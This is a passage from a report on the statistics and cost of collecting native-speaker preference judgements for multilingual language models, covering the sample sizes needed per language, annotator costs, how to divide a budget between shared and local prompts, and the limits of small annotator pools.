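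The value 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For p = 0.55, the top of the fraction is about 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780:

| True win rate | Comparisons per language | Comparisons for 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 113,000 |
| 55% | 780 | 18,000 |
| 60% | 190 | 4,500 |
| 70% | 47 | 1,100 |

Dang and colleagues used 200 prompts per language, enough to detect a win rate of about 60% but usually not one of 55%.

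These numbers apply only if every comparison uses a different prompt and has a winner. If 16% end in a tie, the team would need about 930 comparisons instead of 780. If three people judge each prompt, the team needs fewer prompts but more judgements, because people looking at the same two answers tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, it would need about 520 prompts and 1,560 judgements.

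Testing 23 languages separately will produce some errors by chance. If training changed nothing, about one language would still seem to show a difference. If training produced a 55% win rate in every language, the tests would miss it in about five. A stricter threshold that accounts for the 23 tests would require roughly 1,500 comparisons per language, or 35,000 altogether.

### What would this cost?

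PRISM took its participants 70 minutes on average. At £9 an hour, 1,500 people cost about £15,750, or just under £2 per conversation, before any fees for recruitment. The cost of 18,000 comparisons depends mainly on how long each one takes:

| Basis for the estimate | Cost per comparison | 18,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes at £9 an hour | £0.75 | £13,500 |
| 20 minutes at £9 an hour | £3 | £54,000 |
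| Second-hand estimate for Llama 2 | Just under $8 | About $140,000 |

Both times are guesses. Five minutes may be enough to read two short answers and give a few ratings. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, annotators also write 50 to 250 words explaining each answer's helpfulness score, which could easily take 20 minutes. None of these figures covers prompt writing, and only the Llama 2 estimate might include management. Even so, a large AI company could easily afford such a test, while a university group might have to limit it to a handful of languages.

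### Dividing a fixed budget

The team can give shared prompts, such as a request for help with a job application, to speakers of every language and pool the results. Collecting 200 comparisons in each of 23 languages would give it 4,600, enough to detect an average win rate of about 52%. Local prompts benefit much less from pooling. French speakers can't help establish whether a model has become better at explaining Korean forms of address, so most of the testing budget should go to local prompts.

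The same is probably true of training data. Earlier experiments suggest that general helpfulness transfers fairly well between languages, so native speakers add most when they judge things that outsiders can't. A team that can pay for 3,000 judgements per language might divide them like this:

| Use | Shared prompts | Local prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 200 | 800 |
| Training | 500 | 1,500 |

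Of the 1,500 local training judgements, 1,000 could each cover a different pair, and the other 500 could cover 100 pairs, with five people judging each one. The single judgements cover more topics, and the repeated ones show where speakers disagree. At £0.75 to £3 each, the 3,000 judgements would cost £2,250 to £9,000 per language.

This split is a starting point and should change with the model. If the model still writes clumsy Bengali, its faults will show up in almost any answer, so shared prompts will reveal them as well as local prompts would. Local prompts may also be useful beyond their own culture. Guo and colleagues report that adding examples about foreign cultures improved scores on local questions from 4.69 to 4.87 out of 10 in Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 in Arabic.

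### When there are only a few annotators

In some languages, a team may find only ten people able and willing to do the work. If each makes 78 comparisons, the team gets 780, but the result mostly reflects those ten people's preferences. Suppose speakers' personal win rates for the trained model have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of ten people then has a standard error of at least 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many comparisons each person makes. The team could reliably detect a lead of about 13 points, but not a lead of 5 points. With 100 people, the minimum standard error falls to 1.5 points.

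Ten speakers can still catch answers in the wrong language, bad grammar, factual errors and mistakes about widely known customs, because most speakers would agree on these. But they can't show how opinions on religion or family are distributed among speakers, or whether two dialects need different answers. Splitting them into five who label training data and five who judge the results would make both groups very small.

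Label propagation can extend speakers' judgements, but it can't supply the opinions of people who weren't asked. It also needs many unlabelled answers, which are hard to produce if no model writes the language well. Small AI judges are no substitute. The smallest one that Galatolo and Beloucif tested agreed with existing labels about 50% of the time on three English datasets, which is no better than guessing.

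Individual judgements are also harder to keep when a community is small. Kirk and colleagues removed participants' names but still warn of privacy risks. In a language with a few thousand speakers, someone's age, village and religion may be enough to identify them. A team may have to withhold these details, so outsiders can't check whose views are missing.
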